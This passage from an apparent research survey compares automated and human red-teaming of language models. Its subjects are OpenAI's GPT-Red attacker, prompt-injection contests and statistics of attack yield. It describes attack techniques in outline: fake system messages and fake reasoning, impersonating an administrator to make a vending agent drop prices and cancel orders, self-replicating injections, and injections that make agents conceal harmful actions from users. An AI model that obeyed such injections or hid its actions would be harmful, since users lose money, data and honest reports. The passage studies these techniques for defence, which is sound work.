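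Defenders trained through self-play also improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even when the fixed attacker could test and revise its drafts. This is the best evidence that training the attacker matters, because little else differed between the two setups. Attackers trained against an unchanging defender were effective mainly against that defender and were more prone to mode collapse, though Wallace and colleagues give no figures for this result.

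Even with self-play, early runs with a single defender often led to mode collapse, with the attacker settling on a narrow class of attacks. To fix this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders, preferably ones that resisted different attacks. If one defender ignores fake system messages and another ignores fake reasoning, an attacker that always uses the same trick will keep losing to one of them, so it does better by probing each defender and adapting.

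To check whether this happened, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten one defender against the other eight. Many failed to transfer, so the attacker had evidently learned to tailor its attacks to particular defenders. But the defenders were frozen in this experiment, and failures to transfer don't show how many strategies the attacker had, because two versions of the same trick might each work on only one model. Wallace and colleagues also read GPT-Red's attacks and judged them to be varied, which is useful but gives no figure to compare with other methods.

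### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep its general abilities. After training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced. In a rerun of a 2025 injection contest, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

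GPT-Red also worked against a live system. Andon Labs had built an AI agent called Vendy to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent with a message containing false evidence that it came from a trusted administrator. The attack got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

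After OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, it used the model to generate injections and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders trained alongside GPT-Red. Precursors of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for several earlier releases. The table shows how well GPT-5.6 did against different kinds of attack.

| Attacks | Share resisted by GPT-5.6 | Relation to its training |
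|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 99.95% | Same attacker |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9% | A class that an early GPT-Red had discovered |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the 2025 contest's scenarios | Over 96% | Same attacker, new scenarios |
| Attacks, datasets and domains withheld from training | Just over 50% to 89% | Harder attacks or unfamiliar tasks |
| People's attacks from the 2025 contest | 100% | Written before GPT-5.6 existed |

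The clearest improvement was against fake chain-of-thought attacks. According to OpenAI's announcement, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Sol's ordinary abilities were unaffected, and OpenAI's checks for excessive refusal suggest that it did not become safer just by refusing more requests.

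These comparisons can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in many other ways. The smaller runs with fixed and trained attackers make it likely that self-play caused much of the improvement, but OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

Even at a failure rate of 0.05%, someone who makes 2,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

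The withheld tests are harder. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they beat a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each broad area of work, and everything involving agentic coding. Scores dropped to between just over 50% and 89%, partly because the strongest attacks are bound to produce worse scores than an ordinary sample. Some grading errors also keep the maximum below 100%. Still, training on weak attacks evidently only partly carries over to strong ones. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6.

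### Why a new attacker is a harder test

Training on GPT-Red's attacks makes GPT-5.6 resist the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to write. A low success rate for GPT-Red after this training could mean that GPT-5.6 has become generally better at recognising untrusted instructions, or that it has only learned to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks and still has other weaknesses.

The new scenarios make the contest rerun a slightly better test, because GPT-5.6 could not have memorised the right response to each one. But GPT-Red still wrote the attacks. Although it could test drafts on GPT-5.6 during the rerun, it had been trained against older models, so its training could not have targeted GPT-5.6's particular weaknesses. The perfect score on human attacks is also limited, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for other models and could not adapt them during the replay.

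A stronger test would train a fresh attacker directly against the finished model. Yin and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra in the curriculum experiments described earlier. Given ten attempts at each test case, their attacker succeeded on 87.5% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. If the attempts were independent, its average success rates per attempt were at least 19% and 6%, respectively. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios was below 4%.

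The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the scenarios differed and OpenAI's headline figures are for Sol, which may be more robust than Luna or Terra. But they suggest that a small attacker with the right curriculum can find weaknesses you wouldn't expect from a low failure rate against GPT-Red. The DAN results suggest something similar for jailbreaks. AdvGRPO's defender had learned to resist the attacker it was trained with, but nearly a quarter of the human-written jailbreaks still worked on it.

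The most useful figure to publish would therefore be the success rate of an attacker not trained by the defender's developer, given a stated budget and time to adapt. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI blog post saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness remains far from solved.

### What GPT-Red may miss

GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over a long conversation, and attacks hidden in images. The reported gains for GPT-5.6 come mostly from tests with injections, so they are little evidence of whether it would refuse a user who spent twenty messages working towards a forbidden request. The Next Web reports that human testers still catch things GPT-Red misses. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not explored.

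OpenAI designed the scenarios, trained both sides, chose the graders and ran the tests. It also keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it. This is a sensible precaution, and Christopher Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, has said that training such an attacker would not be trivial for others. But outsiders therefore can't run GPT-Red on another company's model, or check how many distinct weaknesses its successful attacks exploit. They can still attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods, as Yin and colleagues did with related models.

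GPT-Red's goals also shape what it searches for. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were vulnerable to self-replicating prompt injections, which make an agent copy the malicious text into its own emails or files, where other agents may read it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) explains that OpenAI found them in June by adding to GPT-Red's usual goals a requirement that the injection make the model repeat it somewhere public. A GPT-Red-style attacker built on the small model GPT-5.4 mini then found versions that spread through email and files. An attacker without that requirement might have produced such an injection by chance, but it would have received no extra reward for it.

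OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools and has made self-replication one of the attacker's goals for training future models. Outside commentators in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) recommend that companies also limit which agents can write files or send messages, a precaution that works even when the model fails to recognise the attack.

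## Contests between human red-teamers and automated attackers

In OpenAI's rerun of the 2025 injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Nine months earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* had reported that people succeeded in 100% of scenarios and an automated attack in 69%. On a public hacking site, users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, and users who worked by hand solved 47.6%. These percentages aren't directly comparable because they count different things, and the attackers had different amounts of help and numbers of tries.

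### A crowd against a single search

Nasr and colleagues tried to break twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some defences add warnings to the model's instructions or retrain it on known attacks. Others use a second model as a filter, or run a hidden check that an injection should disturb. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

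The study used a trained attacker on four of the defences. The attacker did very well, succeeding on 98% of HarmBench requests against one defence and 100% against another. No people attacked those four defences in the study, so its results don't show how a trained attacker compares with people.

The automated attack that did compete with people was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of earlier injections and their results, then wrote new ones. Another model scored each new injection from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied set of the best ones for later rounds. The search could improve an attack during a job, but the model writing the injections was only prompted, and its weights never changed.

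More than 500 people competed on the human side, in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in which an agent handles someone's messages, files or travel plans. Contestants typed an injection into a box, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether the attack had worked. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. When the automated search attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score, which contestants did not see.

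People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios, each combining one task, one model and one defence. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 tries at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

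The 100% figure therefore compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Nasr and colleagues point this out, and add that the search's results vary a lot between runs, so restarting it would probably help. If each new run had a 20% chance of breaking each of the nine scenarios the search missed, ten more runs would break about eight of them, bringing the search's total to 28 out of 29.

The paper also describes people as more efficient with queries, because the best participant needed as few as 50. That figure appears to count only one successful person's queries. A developer paying for every query would want the total, including queries from participants who were still failing.

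The success rates per submission were far below 100%. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini when it was protected by a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Other combinations of model and defence had rates as high as 44%. Some rates rose when the organisers added a defence. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, went from 9.3% to 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from the contestants. Some may have beaten the undefended version and then reused their attack on the defended one. The rate per submission in an open contest depends on who enters and what they already know, as well as on the target.

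### One person or everyone together

An automated attacker can outperform every individual red-teamer and still do worse than the group. Suppose five people each try the same five scenarios. Each person breaks only one, and no two break the same one, so the average individual success rate is 20% but the group's is 100%. If a program breaks three of the five, its success rate is 60%. Its makers could report that it beat the average person, while a critic could use the same results to report that it lost to the group.

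If all five people had broken the same scenario, the average would still be 20%, but the group's rate would also be 20%. The group's rate therefore depends on both the average and how much people's successes overlap.

The gap grows with the number of red-teamers, much as pass@k grows with the number of tries. If 20 people each have an independent 13% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. The true figure would probably be lower, because real people share tricks and some scenarios are hard for everyone.

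The group's success rate is more relevant to the security of a popular product, because many people will attack it and one working attack can spread. A developer choosing between hiring another tester and running a program for another week needs to know what one tester or one run would add. For that decision, it would be fairer to compare a crowd with many independent runs, or one person with one run that has the same number of tries. In Nasr and colleagues' data, the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios come closest to this, but they may have been unusually keen, and their effort varied from one scenario to the next.

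### What the 84% and the 13% count

The human red-teamers compared with GPT-Red came from a contest that Gray Swan AI ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios with help from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8.

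Each scenario began partway through a conversation. For example, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker could write part of one email in the inbox. The attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Contestants could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. As in the earlier contest, they didn't know which model they were attacking.

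In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a model judged that the agent's final reply hid what had happened. If the agent forwarded a private file but then told the user about it, the attack failed. This is a harder goal than the one in Nasr and colleagues' comparison, where causing the harmful action was enough.

Contestants could try an attack in a chat, where they saw the agent's response but no judge scored it. If the response looked promising, they could submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 successes are equal to 3.2% of the number of chats, or 12.8% of the number of submissions.

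Success rates are much higher when counted by scenario instead of by chat. People succeeded in only 0.5% of chats with Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, but they broke it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%). They succeeded in 8.5% of chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro and broke it in all 37 scenarios. The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of these results.

For the rerun, OpenAI made its own copy of the contest, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement gives both results as shares of scenarios, while the paper by Wallace and colleagues calls them average attack success rates. For GPT-Red, the two measures would be equal if it submitted one final attack per scenario, as it did in training.

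The 13% figure is very unlikely to be the share of scenarios that the crowd broke. Dziemian and colleagues' sample of successful attacks has at most nine for any one model and scenario. It contains 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, so people must have broken that model in at least 13 scenarios, which is 35% of all 37. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, so it probably appeared in fewer than 37 scenarios, which would make the crowd's share higher.

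The 13% is therefore probably an average over people or over attempts, although OpenAI's descriptions don't make clear which. It is close to the 12.8% of submissions that succeeded across the contest, but this may be a coincidence because the 12.8% covers 13 models, many of them easier to attack than GPT-5.1.

The choice of average matters because participation was uneven. About 50 contestants accounted for 88% of the activity, so an average over attempts mostly describes them. An average over people mostly describes the other 414, many of whom made few attempts.

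Failed tries may also count differently for the two sides. GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them, and only its final attack counted. Contestants used their chats in much the same way, but Dziemian and colleagues include every chat when calculating success rates. If the 13% is an average over chats, failed drafts lower the human rate but not GPT-Red's.

GPT-Red may also have had an advantage in testing because it can run its tests automatically. Contestants saw the agent's responses on a web page and had to type or paste each new attempt. They averaged between 500 and 600 chats for each combination of model and scenario, but GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts in total than any other model. OpenAI does not state how many tests the 84% is based on.

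The most useful comparison in the rerun is between people and GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to write a single injection for each scenario without testing it, and it did about as well as the human average of 13%, even though people had been able to watch the agent respond and try again. That average is therefore a low baseline, and weak evidence of what a skilled person can do with time to work on one scenario.

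When GPT-5.5 could test its drafts, its success rate rose considerably. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests, and it tended to run more. Much of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from testing and revising, which an untrained model can also do, and the rest comes from training. GPT-Red probably beat the typical contestant by a wide margin. It may also have beaten the whole crowd, but a fair comparison would be between 84% and the crowd's combined figure, which was at least 35%.

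### Users who wrote programs

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had chosen whether to automate their attacks. The data came from Crucible, a free site run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to make chatbots reveal hidden strings of text or break other rules. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. The site confirms each solution with a digital token, so the results depend much less on a fallible judge than most jailbreak figures do.

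A case here is one user's work on one challenge, however many attempts it took. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the 347 cases where they automated at least part of their work, and in 47.6% of the about 6,300 cases where they worked entirely by hand. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

An automated attack on Crucible was usually a program that a person had written, perhaps with a language model's help, to send prompts. The study therefore compares people who used programs with people who did not, and cannot show how well an attacker model would do on its own.

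A rough check using the paper's results for each challenge shows that the automators' choice of challenges explains hardly any of the gap between their success rate and that of people working by hand. If people working by hand had attempted the same mix of challenges as the automators, with their actual success rate on each one, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. Leaving out the two challenges that people most often automated, which nobody solved by hand, reduces the gap from about 21 percentage points to 17.

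Skill could also explain part of the gap in success rates between automated and manual sessions. Somebody who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably knows more about security than the average visitor, and so might have done better by hand too. Persistence matters as well, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Many of the people who failed by hand may just have lost interest.

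Mulla and colleagues identified automation partly by counting requests, which makes persistence hard to separate from method. They had no record of who had used a program, so they inferred it. Their starting rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. They then applied a statistical classifier, which relied most on the number of requests but also used signs such as regular timing, and had two language models review the likely cases. A person who gave up after six requests therefore counted as a manual failure almost by definition, and a person who solved an easy challenge in six requests counted as a manual success even if a program had sent them.

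Another bias works against automation. People rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so the automated cases probably include many in which manual attempts had already failed. This could explain why users who did everything by program solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who mixed programs with manual work solved only 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining human creativity with automation. Their figures do not show an advantage for the combination, but they may well be right, since people who switch methods halfway are often already stuck.

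The results for individual challenges are too limited to show whether automation helps. On the "turtle" challenge, the success rate was 75% with automation and 8% without, but only about four people had automated it. On "extractor", which more people tried than any other challenge, automators did slightly worse than everyone else (27% against 33%). Successful manual attacks were about five times as fast as successful automated ones at the median, but this comparison is also biased because people were reluctant to automate easy challenges.

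An experiment could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which users are allowed to automate. Without such an experiment, the 22-point gap is good evidence that people who automate solve more challenges, but much weaker evidence that a person would solve more by starting to automate.

### The three comparisons side by side

| | Nasr and colleagues | GPT-Red's rerun | Crucible |
|---|---|---|---|
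| Result | People 100%, search 69% | GPT-Red 84%, people 13% | With automation 69.5%, by hand 47.6% |
| Unit counted | Scenarios broken by at least one person, or by one run of the search | Scenarios for GPT-Red; probably an average over people or attempts for the contestants | One user's work on one challenge |
| Effort | Usually fewer than 500 people per scenario, with no fixed number of tries; up to 800 tries for the search | 464 people in the whole contest; an unstated number of tests for GPT-Red | On average 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual one |
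| Access and feedback | People saw the agent's reasoning and actions; the search saw its output, a score and sometimes a filter's confidence | People saw the conversation and the agent's responses; GPT-Red could test and revise drafts | Both groups saw the chatbot's replies; one typed prompts and the other sent them by program |
| Who chose the goals | The organisers | The contest's organisers | The site's designers |

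The choice between pooled and average success explains most of the reversal between the first two columns. Nasr and colleagues counted the best result that any person achieved, while OpenAI's human figure seems to be some kind of average. If each study had used the other's method, people would have looked much weaker in Nasr's and stronger in OpenAI's. Crucible falls between the two because it counts each user's eventual success without pooling users.

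The automated attackers also improved. Nasr and colleagues wrote that people's advantage held "at least for now", and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the injections for the search, is now several generations old. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 could match the average contestant with one untested attack. Human red-teamers probably did not improve as much in those nine months, but nobody has rerun the 2025 contests with new contestants and current models.

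### What people add and what machines add

The last row of the table is nearly the same in every column because, in all three comparisons, someone else had already decided the attacker's goal and where the attack could go. This suits an automated attacker, which needs a stated goal and a way of scoring success. But it leaves out one of a human red-teamer's most valuable abilities, noticing a danger that nobody has thought to test. If a contestant realised that an agent would obey text hidden in a calendar invitation, but no scenario in the contest included a calendar, the discovery would score nothing even though it might matter more than anything else in the contest.

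For this reason, Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at red-teaming in general. For example, GPT-Red wrote the self-replicating injections described earlier only after OpenAI had added self-replication to its goals.

People can also write an attack that works far beyond the scenario they wrote it for. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped similar attacks from the contest, the largest group had 63 nearly identical ones, all written by one contestant, that presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A crowd is useful partly because it is more likely to include someone who can write such an attack.

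A successful attack on a robust model can be especially valuable. The sample from the contest included 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and when the organisers tried them on the other models, between 44% and 81% of them worked. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Counting successes gives both kinds of attack equal weight, although developers learn much more from the first.

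Automated attackers can invent attacks as well as repeat those that people devised. Nasr and colleagues' search broke a defence called MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it worked. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action again. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of the defence, it worked out how to write injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

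OpenAI credits fake chain-of-thought attacks to an early GPT-Red, but human contestants were also already using fake reasoning in late 2025, in nearly 14,000 attempts. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3%. GPT-Red's versions succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, though the two figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-Red's were direct injections and the contest counted every failed draft. Still, people and GPT-Red seem to have found the same technique independently, and GPT-Red may have made it much more effective.

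Machines have a clearer advantage in persistence. One Crucible challenge asked users to get protected information out of a database through a chatbot. An automated session kept changing its wording and format until it succeeded on the 614th attempt. Few people would have kept going that long. On another challenge, though, a person succeeded on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game.

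A good attacker needs more than persistence. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, repeatedly try to steal data from a coding agent in the same ten tasks. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 got stuck while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. This is one of the few direct tests of what training adds when both attackers can test their ideas, but it is small, with ten tasks and three runs each.

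The number of attacks matters most when a developer wants to train a model as well as test it. The injection contest took three weeks and produced 8,648 successful attacks, spread unevenly across 13 models. According to OpenAI's announcement, exercises like this can't supply enough attacks, or enough variety, for training.

The costs are harder to compare. Each attempt by a person is expensive, but people can start immediately. Training on GPT-Red's scale makes sense only for a company that will use the attacker on many targets. A search like Nasr and colleagues' needs no training and often finds its first success within a few dozen queries, so almost any developer could use it. None of the three comparisons reports what each side spent per distinct weakness, the figure a developer with a fixed budget would most want.

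Developers can use both human red-teamers and automated attackers. People can look for new goals and unfamiliar places to attack, and automated attackers can then try thousands of variations on what people find. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute used both manual red-teaming and automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks against the company's monitoring systems. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests. OpenAI then used those jailbreaks to measure and strengthen the monitoring.

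## How yield changes with effort and over time

"Yield" can mean successes per attempt, the number of distinct weaknesses that a given effort uncovers, or what the same effort finds after each round of repairs. One of these measures can rise while another falls. Running the same attack ten times as often against an unchanged target should produce about ten times as many successes, but it will rarely uncover ten times as many weaknesses. Once the developer repairs the target, the attack may stop working.

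### Successes continue after discoveries stop

Suppose each attempt hits weakness *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, regardless of what happened in earlier attempts. The chance that *n* attempts all miss it is (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, so the expected number of distinct weaknesses found is

Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*]

Take a target with three weaknesses, which an attempt hits 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. No attempt hits more than one.

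| Attempts | Successful attacks | Distinct weaknesses found | Chance that the next attempt finds a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 11 | 1.7 | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 111 | 2.6 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 1,110 | 3.0 | almost zero |

The number of successful attacks rises tenfold from each row to the next. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds about 100 successes but, on average, less than one new weakness. Nearly all the later successes exploit weaknesses the tester already knows about.

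The extra attempts may still be worthwhile, because the rarest weakness could be the most harmful of the three, and a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of finding it.

### Estimating what is left

A real tester doesn't know how many weaknesses there are or how likely each one is, but can still use the Good–Turing estimate. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it, this is the share of samples that occur exactly once, and it approximates the chance that the next sample will be something new. In red-teaming, it is the number of weaknesses found exactly once divided by the number of attempts.

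The estimate works because a weakness that turned up only once could easily have been missed, so one-off finds indicate how many similar weaknesses the tester did miss. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact relationship. The expected number of one-off finds after *n* + 1 attempts, divided by *n* + 1, equals

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*

This is also the chance that attempt *n* + 1 finds something new, which the last column of the table shows.

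In the invented log of fifty attempts described earlier, role-play worked four times and an unusual encoding once. Dividing the one weakness seen only once by the fifty attempts gives an estimated 2% chance that the next attempt will reveal a new weakness. Dividing by the five successes instead gives an estimated 20% chance that the next success will reveal a new weakness.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method from ecology to software testing. Ecologists use the rare species in a sample to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Böhme applied the same idea to fuzzing, in which one program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another to find bugs. In tests on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, his estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. They could also help a tester decide when to stop. Google was giving its fuzzing projects roughly equal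 time, although some stopped making progress within hours and others kept making progress for days.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that when fuzzing has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. This works because a fuzzer also records ordinary events, such as each new path through the program, and an error would count as one more new event. If a red-teamer's attempts all end in identical refusals, there are no such events to record and no one-off finds, so the estimate is zero however few attempts were made. A safer conclusion from zero successes in *n* independent attempts is that the success rate is at most about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

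Small samples are a problem even when some attempts succeed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes an error bound for estimates of the chance of a new discovery. With 10,000 attempts and at 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about five percentage points of the true value. Typical errors are much smaller, but the bound is too loose to distinguish a 0.04% chance from a 4% chance.

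Good–Turing also assumes that attempts are independent and come from the same distribution, which is not true of a trained attacker. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* found that attacks most like earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks most like earlier failures. As mode collapse sets in, one-off finds disappear and the estimate falls towards zero, even if the attacker has never tried whole kinds of attack. Böhme's fuzzer also built on its earlier results without ruining the estimates, but it favoured inputs that did something new, while most attacker models are rewarded for success.

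How many weaknesses seem to remain also depends on how the tester groups the attacks. If every rewording counts as a separate weakness, almost every find is a one-off and the target seems to have endless weaknesses, whereas counting all role-plays as one weakness may make the search look nearly finished from the same log. A judge's mistakes can also look like rare discoveries.

### A straight line in the injection contest

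In the late-2025 injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's total successful attacks against the number of attempts. The lines were roughly straight for all 13 models, so each model's success rate stayed about constant. The organisers reasonably concluded that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack.

The straight lines could have appeared even if contestants had stopped finding new weaknesses. In the three-weakness example, about 11 in 100 attempts succeed whether the tester has found one weakness or all three. The contest's count also included many near-repeats, because the organisers removed duplicates only when the text was identical. Partway through, they also opened a second main batch of scenarios, where contestants could reuse old attacks.

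The changes in slope are more informative. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL began to rise faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. Sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many models. One effective strategy can therefore make successes more frequent even while new strategies are becoming rarer.

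A better test would plot the number of different strategies seen so far against the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues have most of the data for this, since they labelled every attempt with one or more of 27 strategies. But they made that list after the contest by merging nearly a thousand narrower groups, so the curve might level off at 27 even if contestants were still inventing variations that needed separate fixes.

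A second contest produced a curve with the opposite shape. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and the training company Hack The Box held a ten-day competition in September 2025 with 11 challenges. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that solutions came fastest in the first 48 hours and then levelled off. But each player could solve a challenge only once, so the 217 players who solved at least one could have produced at most 2,387 solutions, and they produced 1,772. The curve flattened largely because few possible solutions remained, whereas the injection contest let people score repeatedly with the same trick.

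### A few people make most of the attempts

The top 50 or so of the injection contest's 464 participants accounted for about 88% of its attempts, and about the same share of its submissions and successes. If the same people led in all three, they probably had more successes mainly because they made more attempts. Participation in Anthropic's crowdworker study was similarly uneven.

In the HackerOne contest, 287 of the 504 people who registered solved nothing, while 72 solved all 11 challenges. The gap between stronger and weaker players was widest on the final challenge, which had several layers of defence. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the final one, compared with only one of the 93 who solved between one and nine.

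One person's attempts to find jailbreaks are not independent. Someone who likes role-play will try many role-plays, so their thousandth attempt is less likely to reveal something new than a newcomer's tenth. Suppose only 2% of people would ever think of a particular attack. A group of 464 almost certainly includes such a person, but a group of 50 has only a 64% chance of including one. If a few dozen regulars make most of the attempts in a contest, its hundreds of entrants may try few more kinds of attack than the regulars would alone.

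### More tries per request

The most precise measurements of yield come from Best-of-N, which makes many slightly altered attempts at each request. When John Hughes and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, they found that the success rate followed a power law:

−log(success rate after *N* tries) ≈ *aN*^(−*b*)

For example, if 37% of requests succeed within 100 tries and *b* is 0.5, about 90% should succeed within 10,000. The value of *b* varied widely with the attack, target and judge, so nobody could know it in advance.

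Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explained the curve by how vulnerability varies across requests. If request *i* succeeds with probability θᵢ per try, the share of *K* requests broken after *N* tries is the average of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)^*N*. This is the discovery formula from above, with requests in place of weaknesses. Feng and colleagues assumed that the θᵢ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large *N*, this gives

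success after *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^α

where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If half the requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 80% should succeed within 1,000.

In tests on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges, the formula used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was wrong by 12 points on average because it gives a request with no successes in 100 tries no chance of ever succeeding. A request that works on average once in 500 tries has about an 82% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

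The attack that does best on a single try may also not be the best choice for a long search. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes (ADV-LLM) beat random changes to letters and capitalization on the first try. By the fifteenth try the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The random method evidently had at least a small chance on nearly every request, while ADV-LLM did well on some and had almost no chance on others.

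*Babel* (2026) looked for the cause of the Best-of-N curve in the alterations themselves. Across 7,200 altered versions of each request, the degree of disguise roughly followed a bell curve. A model based on this distribution gave predictions consistent with the observed success rates.

These fits show how many requests on a list an attack will break, but a single weakness could account for all the successes. They also include the judge's errors. A judge that mistakes one refusal in 1,000 for a successful attack would make 63% of requests look broken after 1,000 tries each, even if the model refused every time.

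### Better attackers and more training

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacker instead of the number of tries. They ran four kinds of prompted attack on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success against a given target depended on the gap between the two models' scores and fell quickly once the target was the more capable. Their median fit is

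logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Panfilov and colleagues used this to forecast how a human red-teamer would do against future models, assuming that a person scores 89.8% on the test. The formula gives a success rate of about 49% against a target that scores 85%, 31% against one that matches the person, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

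The study's forecast for people is its weakest part. As Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed exam score is a poor measure of someone who can learn from each success and reuse it. They also note that training could make a weak model a much better attacker than one would expect from its score. Yin and colleagues have since shown this for prompt injection with a small trained attacker.

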